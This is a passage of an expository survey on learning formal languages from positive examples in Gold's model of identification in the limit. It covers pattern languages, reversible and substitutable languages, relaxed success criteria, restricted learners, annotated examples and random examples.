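Every number belongs to infinitely many two-number sets, but the class has finite elasticity because no set in it contains three different numbers. In the increasing chain, each set is finite and is its own characteristic set. The chain has infinite elasticity because, when the examples arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, …, the 2 rules out the guess {1}, the 3 rules out {1, 2}, and so on without end. The one-point deletions have no characteristic sets, because any finite part of one deletion is also contained in infinitely many others. They do have tell-tale sets, because no deletion is a subset of another.

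Mukouchi also discusses a condition from Sato and Moriyama under which it is enough for tell-tale sets to exist. They call a language in the class minimal for a finite set F if it contains F and no other language in the class that contains F is a proper subset of it. A class has *M-finite thickness* if every nonempty finite F has only finitely many minimal languages and every language in the class that contains F has one of them as a subset (possibly itself). If a class has this property and each of its languages has a tell-tale set, then a program can list the tell-tales. M-finite thickness alone doesn't make a class learnable. Every class that contains all the nonempty finite languages has it, because F itself is the only minimal language for F, and these classes include the ones that Gold proved unlearnable.

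### Unions of languages and merged classes

Wright proved that if a class has finite elasticity, then for any fixed k, so does the class of all unions of up to k of its languages. A learner can therefore identify sets such as "all multiples of 4 or of 6" from positive examples.

For unions of two languages, one can prove this with Ramsey's theorem. In the form needed here, the theorem guarantees that if every pair of positions in an infinite set has one of two colors, then some infinite subset has all its pairs the same color. If the unions had infinite elasticity, there would be strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and unions Kₙ = Cₙ ∪ Dₙ, with Cₙ and Dₙ in the original class. Whenever i < n, the string wᵢ belongs to Kₙ, and so to Cₙ or Dₙ. We color the pair (i, n) red if wᵢ is in Cₙ, and blue otherwise.

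Suppose the pairs in an infinite set of positions are all red. For each position n in this set, Cₙ contains the strings at all the earlier positions in the set. It lacks wₙ because the union Kₙ does. The original class therefore has infinite elasticity too, contrary to the assumption. If the pairs are all blue, the same argument works with Dₙ. For unions of up to k languages, the proof uses k colors.

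The limit on the number of languages in a union is necessary. The class containing every single-string language and the set of all strings has finite thickness. But the class of all finite unions of these languages contains every nonempty finite language and an infinite one, so it is unlearnable by Gold's theorem.

Merging two classes collects their languages into one class without adding unions of those languages. The merged class can be unlearnable even if both original classes are learnable, because a tell-tale set rules out only the smaller languages in its own class, and the other class may add infinitely many more. For example, when the set of all integers is the only language in its class, the empty set is a tell-tale for it. Once the class also includes the sets that omit exactly one integer, no finite set is a tell-tale for the set of all integers.

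Merging two classes preserves finite elasticity. If the merged class had infinite elasticity, infinitely many of the languages Kₙ would come from one of the two original classes. Those languages and the corresponding strings would show that this class already had infinite elasticity, as the one-point deletions do. Merging does not always preserve identifiability, but Charikar and colleagues show that a learner allowed k guesses at a time can identify any merger of k identifiable classes.

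## Language classes that can be learned from positive examples, and the algorithms

Gold's theorem shows that the class of all regular languages cannot be learned from positive examples, but a class that leaves out enough of the finite languages can be learnable. Several such classes contain languages that people want to learn. In each, a restriction on the candidate languages determines how far a learner can safely generalize from a few examples.

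### Pattern languages

Angluin introduced pattern languages in 1980. A *pattern* is a non-empty string of constants (letters of the alphabet) and variables such as x and y. Its language is the set of strings you can get by replacing each variable with a non-empty string of constants, using the same replacement wherever a variable recurs. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, the pattern x1x generates 010 (x is 0), 111 (x is 1) and 00100 (x is 00). It does not generate 011, because the two copies of x would differ.

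The pattern languages do not correspond to any single level of Gold's scale. The pattern xx generates every string that consists of a shorter string written twice, and this language is not context-free. But no pattern generates the finite language {01, 10}, so Gold's theorem does not apply to the class.

Suppose the learner has seen 010, 111 and 00100. Every replacement is non-empty, so a pattern cannot be longer than any string it generates, and this one has at most three symbols. There are only finitely many such patterns, ignoring the names of the variables. Only 14 generate 010, ranging from x, which generates every non-empty string, to 010, which generates only itself. The same argument applies to any string, so the class has finite thickness and is therefore learnable.

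Angluin's learner guesses a *descriptive* pattern, one that generates all the examples and whose language does not properly contain another pattern language that includes them. It lists the patterns no longer than the shortest example, discards any that fail to generate some example, and picks the most specific of the longest that remain. In this example, the longest are x1x, x1y, xyx and xyz. The most specific is x1x, because substituting for variables turns each of the other three into it. The learner can ignore shorter patterns because a pattern's shortest strings are as long as the pattern, so a shorter pattern's language never fits inside a longer one's.

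The guesses converge because the shortest strings of a pattern language form a tell-tale set, as Shinohara (1986) notes in *Inductive Inference of Formal Systems from Positive Data*. For x1x, these strings are 010 and 111. Any three-symbol pattern that generates both is either x1x or a more general pattern, so the learner settles on x1x once both have appeared.

Shinohara also extended the result to languages with one base pattern and one recursive rule. For example, the base a and the rule "if x is in the language, so is xx" give the language a, aa, aaaa and so on, which is not a pattern language. This larger class is learnable although it lacks finite thickness.

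Finding a descriptive pattern can take a long time. Even deciding whether a given pattern generates a given string is NP-complete, since there may be many ways to divide the string among the variables. If any NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), so could every problem whose solutions are easy to check. That would mean P = NP, which most researchers doubt. According to Lange and colleagues, Angluin's learner cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

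### A faster learner that contradicts its data

Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen found a much faster method in 1991. Their learner takes the first example as its first guess, then handles each new example according to its length:

1. If the example is longer than the current guess, the learner ignores it.
2. If the example is shorter, it becomes the new guess.
3. If the lengths are equal, the learner compares the two position by position. It keeps a symbol where they agree and puts a variable where they differ. Two positions get the same variable only if they have the same pair of symbols, one from the old guess and one from the example.

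| Example | Guess | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 00100 | 00100 | first example |
| 010 | 010 | shorter than the guess |
| 111 | x1x | the first and third positions both pair 0 with 1 |
| 0111011 | x1x | longer than the guess |

The second guess, 010, generates only itself, so it contradicts the first example. The learner is therefore not *consistent*, meaning that its guesses do not always fit all the data so far. It still converges to the right pattern, because the shortest strings of the target determine the pattern and all of them eventually appear. The learner does not have to solve the NP-complete problem of matching strings to patterns, and it needs to store only its current guess. With an improvement by Peter Rossmanith and Thomas Zeugmann, each update takes time proportional to the length of the strings involved.

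Wiehagen and Zeugmann proved that, unless P = NP, no consistent learner that answers with patterns can work in polynomial time, even from an informant that supplies all the counterexamples. Lange and Wiehagen's learner gives up consistency and works in polynomial time from positive examples alone.

The learner may also need only a few examples, if they are the right ones. In m of the target's shortest strings over an alphabet of s letters, the letters at each position form one of sᵐ possible columns. The s columns that repeat a single letter look like constants, which leaves sᵐ − s columns to tell variables apart. A pattern with seven variables therefore needs four well-chosen examples over a two-letter alphabet and two over a ten-letter alphabet.

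### Patterns whose variables may be empty

In 1982 Takeshi Shinohara allowed variables to stand for the empty string, which gives the *erasing* pattern languages. The pattern x1x then also generates 1. A pattern can now be longer than a string it generates, so 1 also belongs to the languages of xx1, xxx1, xxxx1 and so on, and the class no longer has finite thickness. Whether it is still learnable depends on the size of the alphabet.

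The table gives the results that Reidenbach proves or reports in *Discontinuities in pattern inference*.

| Letters in the alphabet | All erasing patterns | Patterns made only of variables |
|---|---|---|
| one | learnable | learnable |
| two | not learnable | not learnable |
| three or four | not learnable | learnable |
| five or more | left open | learnable |
| infinitely many | learnable | learnable |

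In his proofs, Reidenbach looks for tell-tale sets. This is difficult because a pattern can generate the same string in several ways. The pattern x0y generates 0010 with x empty, with x as 0, or with x as 001, but it generates 011 in only one way. A string that can be generated in many ways is weak evidence about which variables the pattern contains, and such strings are harder to avoid when the alphabet is small.

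Pattern languages become learnable again if no variable occurs more than once in a pattern, if all the variables in a pattern occur equally often, or if there is a fixed limit on how many different variables a pattern has. However, Freydenberger and Reidenbach show in *Inferring Descriptive Generalisations of Formal Languages* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a descriptive erasing pattern for every finite sample.

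Angluin found a similar contrast among regular expressions built only from letters, concatenation and repetition. If repetition means "one or more times", each string belongs to finitely many of the languages and the class is learnable. If it means "zero or more times", the class is unlearnable over any alphabet with at least two letters.

### Reversible languages

Few regular languages are pattern languages. Programs usually represent a regular language as an automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the string if it ends in a final state. An automaton is deterministic if the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In "Inference of reversible languages" (Journal of the ACM, 1982), Angluin studied automata that are deterministic in both directions. A *zero-reversible* automaton is deterministic, has at most one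 final state, and has no two states that lead to the same state on the same symbol.

To learn such a language, Angluin's algorithm first builds a *prefix tree*, an automaton that accepts exactly the sample and has one state for every beginning of an example. It then merges states until the automaton is zero-reversible. Suppose the sample consists of "birds sing", "children sing" and "birds fly", with each word as one symbol. The tree has a start state, a state after "birds", a state after "children" and three final states. The algorithm merges the three final states into one. Because the states after "birds" and "children" then both lead to the final state on "sing", it merges them as well. The resulting automaton has three states and is zero-reversible, but it also accepts "children fly", which is not in the sample.

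That conclusion follows because, in a zero-reversible language, two beginnings that share one ending share all their endings. Given the sample 0 and 00, the same procedure merges all the states into one, and the resulting automaton accepts every string of zeros, including the empty one. The finite language {0, 00} is not zero-reversible, so the class doesn't contain every finite language and Gold's theorem doesn't apply to it.

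The algorithm makes only the merges that the definition requires, so it produces the smallest zero-reversible language that contains the sample. If the target is zero-reversible, the guess therefore never includes a string outside it. The guess equals the target once the examples cover every state and transition of the target's automaton by fixed shortest routes, and a finite sample is enough to do this. The running time is almost proportional to the total length of the sample.

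Angluin also defined a more cautious version for each number k. In a *k-reversible* language, two beginnings with a common ending are interchangeable only if they also have the same last k symbols. With k = 1, "birds" and "children" end in different symbols, so the learner does not treat them as interchangeable or add "children fly". For a fixed k, the running time grows at most with the cube of the sample's length. *Reversible Automata and Induction of the English Auxiliary System* applies the method with k = 1 to sequences of English auxiliary verbs, such as "could have been". The program learns the whole system from half of the possible sequences.

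Every finite language is k-reversible for a large enough k, so by Gold's theorem, the class of languages that are k-reversible for some k can't be learned from positive examples. The user therefore has to choose k in advance. If k is too small for the target language to be k-reversible, the learner overgeneralizes.

### Substitutable context-free languages

Reversibility concerns the beginnings and endings of sentences, but in natural languages people also swap phrases in the middle. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed discovering grammatical categories by seeing which expressions occur in the same surroundings. *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) turned this idea into a learning algorithm with a proof.

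The *context* of a substring is whatever comes before and after it. A sample can show that two substrings have some context in common, but a grammar needs to know whether they have all their contexts in common. Clark and Eyraud bridge the gap by restricting the class. A language is *substitutable* if any two substrings that share one context share every context. Their learner builds a grammar in three steps:

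1. It lists every substring of the examples and links any two that occur in the same context.
2. It puts substrings in the same category if a chain of links connects them. The complete examples all share the empty context, so they form one category, the sentences.
3. For each way of cutting a substring in two, it adds a rule that the category of the whole can consist of the category of the first part followed by that of the second. For each single symbol, it adds a rule that the symbol's category can produce it.

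Suppose the examples are c and acb. They are interchangeable, so the learner can replace the c inside acb with acb, which gives aacbb. By repeating this step, it finds the language of all strings with some number of a's, followed by one c and the same number of b's. From the examples a and aa, it infers all non-empty strings of a's.

If the target is substitutable, every such replacement turns one member into another, so the guess never has false positives. A sample is large enough once it contains one suitable string for each rule in a grammar of the target. The running time is polynomial in the total length of the sample.

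Many simple languages are not substitutable. One example, without the c in the middle, is the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The substrings a and aab share a context because both can appear between a and bb, giving the members aabb and aaabbb. But replacing the second a of aaabbb with aab gives aaababbb, which is not a member.

Clark and Eyraud tried the learner on a very small artificial set of English sentences. Some of the sentences made "the man" interchangeable with "the man who is hungry", and "hungry" interchangeable with "ordering dinner". The learner derived "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" from "is the man hungry?", although no question in its data had a relative clause. It did not derive the ungrammatical version that moves the wrong "is" to the front.

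The same rule produces errors as soon as the data are more varied. If the data also included "the hungry man left", the learner would accept "the ordering dinner man left", because it treats "hungry" and "ordering dinner" as the same category everywhere. English is not a substitutable language, because its expressions routinely share some contexts and differ in others. Chains of links then spread each error further. The experiment shows that a learner can get a structural rule right without direct examples of it, but Clark and Eyraud do not present the algorithm as suitable for learning grammars on a large scale.

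Yoshinaka's *Identification in the Limit of k, l-Substitutable Context-Free Languages* describes substitutability as the context-free counterpart of zero-reversibility and extends it the way Angluin extended zero-reversibility. Two substrings then count as interchangeable only if they also begin with the same k symbols and end with the same l symbols.

### Fitting a small automaton

Engineers who want to understand a system from records of its behavior often look for the smallest automaton that fits them. This is a sensible goal when the records include both positive and negative examples, although the problem is NP-complete. If there are only positive examples, the smallest automaton is useless, because it has a single state and accepts every string. Looking for the smallest language instead doesn't help, because that language contains only the sample and so doesn't generalize at all.

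Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko combined the two aims in 2018. Their method finds an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the examples and is *language-minimal*, meaning that no other such automaton has a language that is a proper subset of its own. If the target language needs at most n states, the method identifies it in the limit. Over a fixed alphabet there are only finitely many candidate languages, so the examples eventually rule out every candidate that does not contain the target, and the target is then the only minimal one. The user has to choose n, just as Angluin's method requires a choice of k.

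In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (AAAI 2026), Bordais and Neider count strings instead of comparing languages. They look for an automaton with at most n states that accepts as few strings of length at most 2n − 2 as possible. Two automata with at most n states and different languages always disagree on some string within this length. So if one language is properly contained in another, its automaton has a lower count, and an automaton with the lowest count is therefore language-minimal.

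For example, suppose the sample is 0, 00, 000 over the alphabet {0, 1}, with n = 2. Seven strings have length at most 2, including the empty one. The automaton that accepts everything has a count of seven, while one that accepts only strings of zeros has a count of three, the lowest possible. The automaton for "strings that end in 0" also has a count of three, so the method does not always give a unique answer.

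Bordais and Neider proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most n states accepts the whole sample and has a count of at most a given number. This was the first complexity result directly about learning automata from positive examples only. The result also yields an algorithm that halves the range of possible counts at each step, using a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints) to check whether a lower count is possible. The number of solver calls is polynomial in n, whereas the best earlier bound, for a 2023 algorithm by Rajarshi Roy and colleagues, was exponential. The hardness result does not settle whether finding a language-minimal automaton by another method is equally hard.

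Bordais and Neider tested an implementation based on integer programming, another kind of constraint solving, on 28 samples of about 1,000 strings each, and it was far slower than the older algorithm. The older algorithm never needed more than about 20 rounds, so its poor worst-case bound did not matter. They had more success when they used a quick random search to find an automaton with a low count and started the older algorithm from it. This combination was clearly faster on three of the ten samples that took the older algorithm alone at least 500 seconds.

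Another approach gives the learner more information with each example. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade study whether automata with at most n states can be learned when the learner is also told which symbols could come next.

### What counts as efficient

Efficiency is hard to define for a learner that succeeds only in the limit. Lange and colleagues show that requiring a learner to update its guess in polynomial time does not restrict what can be learned, because any learner can meet the requirement by postponing its work. After n examples, the modified learner runs the original for n steps on each prefix of the data and outputs the guess from the longest prefix on which the original has finished. This takes about n² steps. Every computation of the original eventually finishes, so the modified learner reaches the same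 final guess, only later.

Limiting the total time until the final guess doesn't solve the problem. If the limit may depend on the total length of the examples so far, a learner can wait for long examples and then use the extra time they allow. If the limit depends only on the size of the target, no computable limit works, because the decisive example may appear arbitrarily late in the text. Requiring consistency doesn't help either, since a learner that may guess "all strings" can always be consistent by doing so. One can also require the learner to be conservative, but the consistency requirement would still exclude Lange and Wiehagen's learner, one of the fastest known.

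Colin de la Higuera proposed a definition in 1997 that limits both time and data. The learner must compute each guess in time polynomial in the size of the sample. Each target must also have a set of examples, polynomial in the size of the target's description, that guarantees a correct guess whenever the sample includes it. This works well for automata, but Clark and Eyraud point out that it fails for context-free grammars. A grammar with n short rules, each doubling the output of the one before, can generate a single string of 2ⁿ letters, so its only example is exponentially longer than its description. Limiting only the number of examples would be too lenient, because a learner given one very long example could then run for a very long time. Clark and Eyraud found no agreed remedy in 2007 and kept de la Higuera's definition with this reservation.

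Another solution is to measure the expected time on random texts instead of the worst-case time. Rüdiger Reischuk and Zeugmann did this for patterns with one variable, such as x1x. For almost all reasonable distributions of the strings that replace the variable, the expected number of examples their learner needs does not grow with the length of the pattern, and its total running time is proportional to that length.

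## Changing what counts as success, what the learner may do and what it is shown

We can get around Gold's theorem by restricting the class, or by keeping the class and changing his definition of learning. Some changes to the definition make more classes learnable, some make fewer learnable, and a few that look important don't affect which classes are learnable.

### Correct guesses that never settle

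Gold's learner must eventually repeat one correct description forever, which learning theorists call *explanatory* learning. In *behaviorally correct* learning, every guess from some point on must be correct, but the descriptions may keep changing. A learner could alternate between "even numbers" and "multiples of 2" forever.

This freedom doesn't help a learner with unlimited computing power, because it can replace each guess with the first position on the list that has the same language. It also doesn't help a computable learner whose guesses are membership tests. After n examples, such a learner can compare its guess with each of the first n languages on the list, using the first n strings, and output the first language that agrees. Once all the original guesses are correct, these comparisons eventually rule out every incorrect language earlier in the list, so the output settles on the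 target.

The freedom does help if a guess may be a program that only lists the language's members. One example is a class made up of the infinite languages Bₑ = {(e, 0), (e, 1), …} and finite decoys. Each decoy {(e, 0), …, (e, m)} stops at the highest item that the program Pₑ has listed by some step, plus a flag if Pₑ later lists a higher item. No computable learner can identify this class in Gold's sense, because no program can list its tell-tale sets.

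A computable learner can still be behaviorally correct. If it sees a flag, it can work out the decoy exactly. Otherwise, let (e, j) be the highest of the first n examples. The learner guesses a program that lists (e, 0), …, (e, j) and then runs Pₑ. If the highest item Pₑ has listed is not (e, j) after n steps or at any later point, the program goes on to list all of Bₑ.

If the target is a decoy without a flag, Pₑ never lists anything above the decoy's top item, so for large enough n the guessed program stops in the right place. If the target is Bₑ, j keeps growing. Once j is large enough, Pₑ either never reaches (e, j) or eventually goes past it, and in both cases the guessed program lists all of Bₑ. From then on, the learner still outputs a new program each time j grows, but all of these programs are correct.

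### Errors in the final guess

Another relaxation lets the final guess differ from the target on a few items, called *anomalies*. Tabe and Zeugmann (1995), in *Two Variations of Inductive Inference of Languages from Positive Data*, proved that each additional anomaly allowed makes more classes learnable from text. Allowing anomalies makes no difference when learning from an informant, because Gold's enumeration method already identifies every class Tabe and Zeugmann consider.

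An example with sets of integers shows why permitting errors helps when learning from texts. The class contains every set that lacks at most a integers, including the full set. A learner that always answers "all integers" makes at most a errors. If only a − 1 errors are permitted, every learner fails. A learner that succeeds on the full set must have a locking sequence, after which it keeps some guess H that differs from the full set on at most a − 1 integers. The target can then be the set that lacks a integers that are in H but have not yet appeared. The learner still guesses H, which wrongly includes them, so it makes at least a errors.

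The two relaxations can also be combined. With a = 2 and one permitted error, a learner can fix an order on the integers and always guess that only the earliest unseen one is missing. If two integers are missing, it settles on a guess with one error. If none is missing, it changes its guess forever, but each guess is wrong about only one integer. This learner is therefore behaviorally correct with one error, although no learner can always settle on a guess with at most one error.

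Gold's class of {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers, remains unlearnable from positive examples even if the learner's guess may contain any finite number of errors. A guess with only finitely many errors for the full set is infinite, so it has infinitely many false positives for every finite target.

### Several guesses at a time

In *list identification*, the learner makes k guesses at every step, and from some point on at least one of them must be correct. Two guesses are enough when the target is either the set of all integers or a set that lacks exactly one integer. One guess is always the set of all integers. The other is the set that lacks only the earliest unseen integer in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, and it is correct from some point on whenever the target lacks one integer.

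Charikar and colleagues show that two guesses are no longer enough if the class also contains every set that lacks exactly two integers. Their adversary works as follows:

1. It lists all the integers in order until one of the two guesses is "all integers".
2. It holds back an unseen integer i and lists the others until one guess is "everything except i". If the other guess is no longer "all integers", it returns to step 1.
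3. Otherwise it also holds back an unseen integer j and continues until one guess is "everything except i and j". The learner has room for only one other guess. If that guess is "all integers", the adversary returns to step 2 with the same i. If not, it returns to step 1.

Each time the adversary returns to a step, it resumes with the earliest integer it has not shown and is not holding back. If the adversary returns to step 1 infinitely often, every integer appears, but "all integers" is missing from the guesses infinitely often. If it stops returning to step 1, it keeps returning to step 2 with one fixed i, and the learner fails in the same way on "everything except i". If the adversary waits forever at any step, the learner fails on the language the adversary is waiting for.

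In general, a class is identifiable with k guesses exactly when it splits into k identifiable classes. Given such a split, the learner can run one learner for each part and output all their guesses. To prove the converse for two guesses, Charikar and colleagues use a nested version of Angluin's condition. Each language L must have a finite subset T such that every proper subset of L in the class that contains T has an ordinary tell-tale. They put a language in the second part if it contains the set T of some larger language, so every language in that part has an ordinary tell-tale. No language in the first part contains the T of a larger one, so there the sets T are tell-tales. For the integers and their one-point deletions, T can be empty for the full set, so all the deletions go in the second part.

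A learner needs k + 1 guesses to learn the class of sets that lack at most k integers, and no fixed number of guesses is enough for the class of all sets that lack only finitely many. Charikar and colleagues point out that extra guesses do not help in ordinary classification, because the learner can test its k candidates on further labeled data and keep the best. A text contains only positive examples, so no further example can show that a candidate is too large.

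Randomness gives the same advantage as extra guesses. Tabe and Zeugmann cite a theorem by Meyer that learners that flip coins and succeed with a probability above 1/(n + 1) and up to 1/n can learn exactly the classes that a team of n learners can when only one member has to succeed. For the integers and their one-point deletions, a learner can flip a coin once to choose between the two guesses and follow that guess forever, which succeeds with probability 1/2 on every text. No learner can guarantee a higher probability, because the class would then be learnable with a single guess and no coin.

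### Restrictions on the learner

The effect of a restriction on the learner often depends on whether the learner has to be computable.

| Restriction | Learner with unlimited computing power | Computable learner |
|---|---|---|
| Change a guess only when an example contradicts it | no loss | learns fewer classes |
| Use only the set of examples and their number | no loss | no loss |
| Use only the set of examples | no loss | learns fewer classes |
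| Remember only the current guess | learns fewer classes | learns fewer classes |

A conservative learner with access to all the tell-tale sets can wait until a language's tell-tale has appeared before guessing that language. Such a guess never properly contains the target, so if it is wrong, some later example contradicts it. A computable learner may be unable to determine when a tell-tale is complete, as with the class that Lange and colleagues built from the halting problem.

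Requiring a learner to ignore the order of the examples does not reduce what can be learned, because Angluin's learner already ignores order. It uses only the set of examples and their number n, and n determines how long it runs the tell-tale program. Repeated examples therefore give it more time to compute, even though they contain no new information.

A computable learner that also ignores the number of examples lacks this clock and fails on the halting class. That class contains each Aₖ = {(k, 0), (k, 1), …}, plus the finite sets {(k, 0), …, (k, m)} for m from 1 to s if the k-th program halts on input k after s steps. Suppose a computable learner could identify this class from the set of examples alone. We could give it {(k, 0), …, (k, m)} for m = 1, 2, 3, … until its guess includes (k, m + 1), which must happen because it identifies Aₖ. If this finite set were in the class, the learner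 would fail to identify it, because it would keep the same wrong guess however often the examples were repeated. The set is therefore not in the class, which means the k-th program either halts in fewer than m steps or never halts. Running the program for m steps would show which, and so solve the halting problem.

Limited memory is a different kind of restriction, because the learner loses information about the text. *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2006) defines an *iterative* learner as one that computes each guess from its previous guess and the newest example. It can store some examples in the description it outputs, but not an ever-growing number, because its guesses must eventually stop changing. Lange and Wiehagen's fast learner for patterns is iterative.

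A learner with full memory can learn the class that contains the set of positive whole numbers and every finite set that includes 0, but an iterative learner cannot. The learner with full memory guesses "all positive numbers" until 0 appears, and then guesses the set of numbers it has seen. An iterative learner must, after some finite sample, settle on "all positive numbers" and keep that guess as long as it sees only positive numbers, so it keeps no record of a new positive number x that comes next. If the text then continues 0, 0, 0, …, the learner gives the same answers whether or not x appeared, even though only one of the two targets contains x.

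Jain and Kinber also consider a teacher who names a false positive whenever the learner's guess has any. With this help, an iterative learner can identify every class given by a list and a membership test, although it sometimes has to guess languages from outside the class. A successful learner needs only finitely many of these counterexamples.

### Wrong and missing examples

A single wrong item in a text can make a learnable class unlearnable. The one-point deletions of the integers are learnable from ordinary texts. But Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, observe that a list of all the integers is a text with one wrong item for each of these deletions. More generally, if two languages each have at most k members that the other lacks, a list of both languages' members, without repetitions, is a text with at most k wrong items for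 either language.

Missing examples can also make languages indistinguishable. If a text for the even numbers may leave some out, it may contain only the multiples of 4, and the learner then can't tell which of the two languages is the target. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* therefore uses a weaker criterion of success, under which the final guess must contain everything in the text and nothing outside the target. "Multiples of 4" is then an acceptable answer for either target. The paper characterizes the classes of languages for which a learner can meet this criterion.

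*Robust Identification in the Limit from Incomplete Positive Data* (2023) studies texts in which certain kinds of examples never appear. The motivation comes partly from linguistics, where the sound sequences that a natural language permits can be described as the intersection of several formal languages. Someone trying to learn one of these formal languages hears only words that also belong to all the others.

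### Pairs with one member of the target

Li and colleagues also replace single examples with unordered pairs in which exactly one item belongs to the target, and the learner is not told which. Every member of the target must appear in some pair, but not every non-member has to.

On error-free data, fewer classes are identifiable from such pairs than from an ordinary text. Suppose a class consists of two languages with no common members, {a₁, a₂, …} and {b₁, b₂, …}. One ordinary example identifies the target, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … fit both languages. Li and colleagues proved that a class is identifiable from pairs exactly when it meets Angluin's condition and, whenever neither of two languages in the class contains the other, the two share a member and together contain every item.

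This extra condition works because a shared member c must appear in a pair with some item outside the target. If the two languages together contain everything, that item belongs to the other language. Both items in the pair then belong to the other language, which rules that language out.

If the data contain errors, pairs can be better than a text. When the target is "everything except s", every correct pair contains s. The learner counts the pairs that leave out each integer and guesses that s is the integer with the lowest count. Only wrong pairs leave out s, while the count for every other integer grows without limit. The learner therefore succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs, whereas no learner can succeed on an ordinary text with even one wrong item.

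### Examples with annotations

Several recent papers attach extra information to each positive example, partly because language models learn better from commented code and worked solutions. The table shows four kinds of annotation for the string 00 when the target is either the set of all strings of zeros or the set of all strings over {0, 1}. Both targets include the empty string, which is one of the three prefixes of 00, along with 0 and 00 itself.

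| Annotation of 00 | Target: strings of zeros | Target: all strings |
|---|---|---|
| States of the accepting machine | p, p, p | p, p, p |
| Symbols that can follow each prefix | 0, then 0, then 0 | 0 or 1 each time |
| One color for each prefix | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| One color for the whole string | red | blue |

In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) give the learner each string with a trace of the steps by which a machine accepts it. They prove that a learner given perfect traces can identify the class of all languages that Turing machines can recognize. Without traces, a learner cannot identify even the class of regular languages.

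For finite automata, the learner can rebuild the machine from the states and transitions in the traces. The rebuilt machine never accepts a string outside the target, and it is complete once every transition that the target uses has appeared. In the table, the traces of 00 are the same for both targets. They show state p returning to itself only on 0, so the learner guesses "strings of zeros". If the target is the set of all strings, a later example will contain a 1 and show the other transition. Gold's adversary can no longer make an infinite language look finite, because an automaton that accepts arbitrarily long strings has to return to an earlier state.

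These annotations are very detailed. For a Turing machine, each step includes the contents of the memory tape, and the trace can be much longer than the string. Peng and colleagues also study incomplete and corrupted traces, and show how much error a learner can tolerate for different types of language.

With next-symbol labels, the learner finds out, for each prefix of an example, whether the prefix is in the language and which symbols can follow it on the way to some member. The labels don't depend on a machine's internal states, and over an alphabet of k letters they take k + 1 bits per prefix. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that any two different minimal automata give different labels for some string in the target, so the labels are enough to identify automata with at most n states. The labels provide negative evidence. If 1 cannot follow the empty string, no string that begins with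 1 is in the language. Knowing only which prefixes are members would not help distinguish the two targets in the table, because every prefix of 00 belongs to both.

Learning from these labels can still take too long. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) starts with an automaton A that reads strings of N bits and builds another that accepts every string u1, where u has N bits, but accepts u0 exactly when A accepts u. The examples are all of the form u1. Either bit can follow any prefix shorter than N bits, so the labels there contain no information. The label for 0 after u shows whether A accepts u, so predicting it is as hard as learning A from strings labeled "accepted" or "rejected". A method that did this efficiently from random examples, even approximately, could break the RSA encryption system. Bhattamishra,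 Blunsom and Kanade had claimed in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible, but they now say that claim was incorrect.

*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* reduces the annotation to one of k + 1 colors for each prefix, which is enough to identify every countable class. The color is the number of letters that can follow the prefix, plus one if the prefix is itself a member. In the table, every prefix of 00 is a member, so its color is 1 + 1 = 2 in the language of strings of zeros and 1 + 2 = 3 in the language of all strings.

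The learner can detect overgeneralization from the colors because a prefix never has a lower color in a larger language, and at least one prefix of some member of the smaller language has a higher one. Suppose a string z is in the larger language L′ but not in the smaller language L. If some member of L begins with z, then z has a higher color in L′, where it counts as a member. Otherwise, let w be the longest prefix of z that begins some member of L. The next letter of z can follow w in L′ but not in L, so w has a higher color in L′. The learner can therefore go down the list and guess the first language that fits both the examples and their colors, without using tell-tale sets.

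In *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) need only two colors, with one color for each whole string, provided that every language in the class is infinite. For each pair of languages in which L is a proper subset of L′, they choose a string in L longer than any chosen before, and color it red in L and blue in L′. All other strings are blue. If the target is L, the red string eventually appears and rules out L′. A third color, used for every string of a finite language, extends the method to classes that include finite languages.

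Whoever assigns these colors must know the whole class, so the colors work more like a prearranged code than like comments in a program. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju also prove that one fixed two-color scheme for all infinite languages works for every countable class of them. Their proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no usable rule for assigning the colors. They show that this is unavoidable with any finite number of colors, because no *Borel* scheme works for every countable class, and practically all explicit constructions are Borel.

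## Positive examples drawn at random

Gold's adversary can delay any string for arbitrarily long. In a random version of the model, each example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that gives every member of the target a positive probability and every other string probability zero. Angluin studied this version in a 1988 technical report, "Identifying languages from stochastic examples". With probability 1, every member of the target eventually appears, so the draws form a text. A learner that succeeds on every text therefore also succeeds on random examples. Whether randomness makes more classes learnable depends on what the learner knows about the distribution.

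### How absence becomes evidence

Suppose the target is either {a} or {a, b}, and if it is {a, b}, each example is b with probability 0.1. The first 44 examples are all a. This is certain if the target is {a}, but has probability 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%, if the target is {a, b}. Although no example contradicts {a, b}, a learner that started with even odds should now favor {a} by about 103 to 1, because b should have appeared by now if it were in the target.

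Linguists call this kind of inference indirect negative evidence. Chater and Vitányi, in *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), give the example of a learner who has heard "went" many times and never "goed". If "goed" were a word, somebody would probably have said it. This inference would be unsafe on an arbitrary text.

The learner also needs some idea of how often the missing string should appear. If b might have a probability of one in a million, 44 a's in a row are likely under either hypothesis.

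### Horning's theorem

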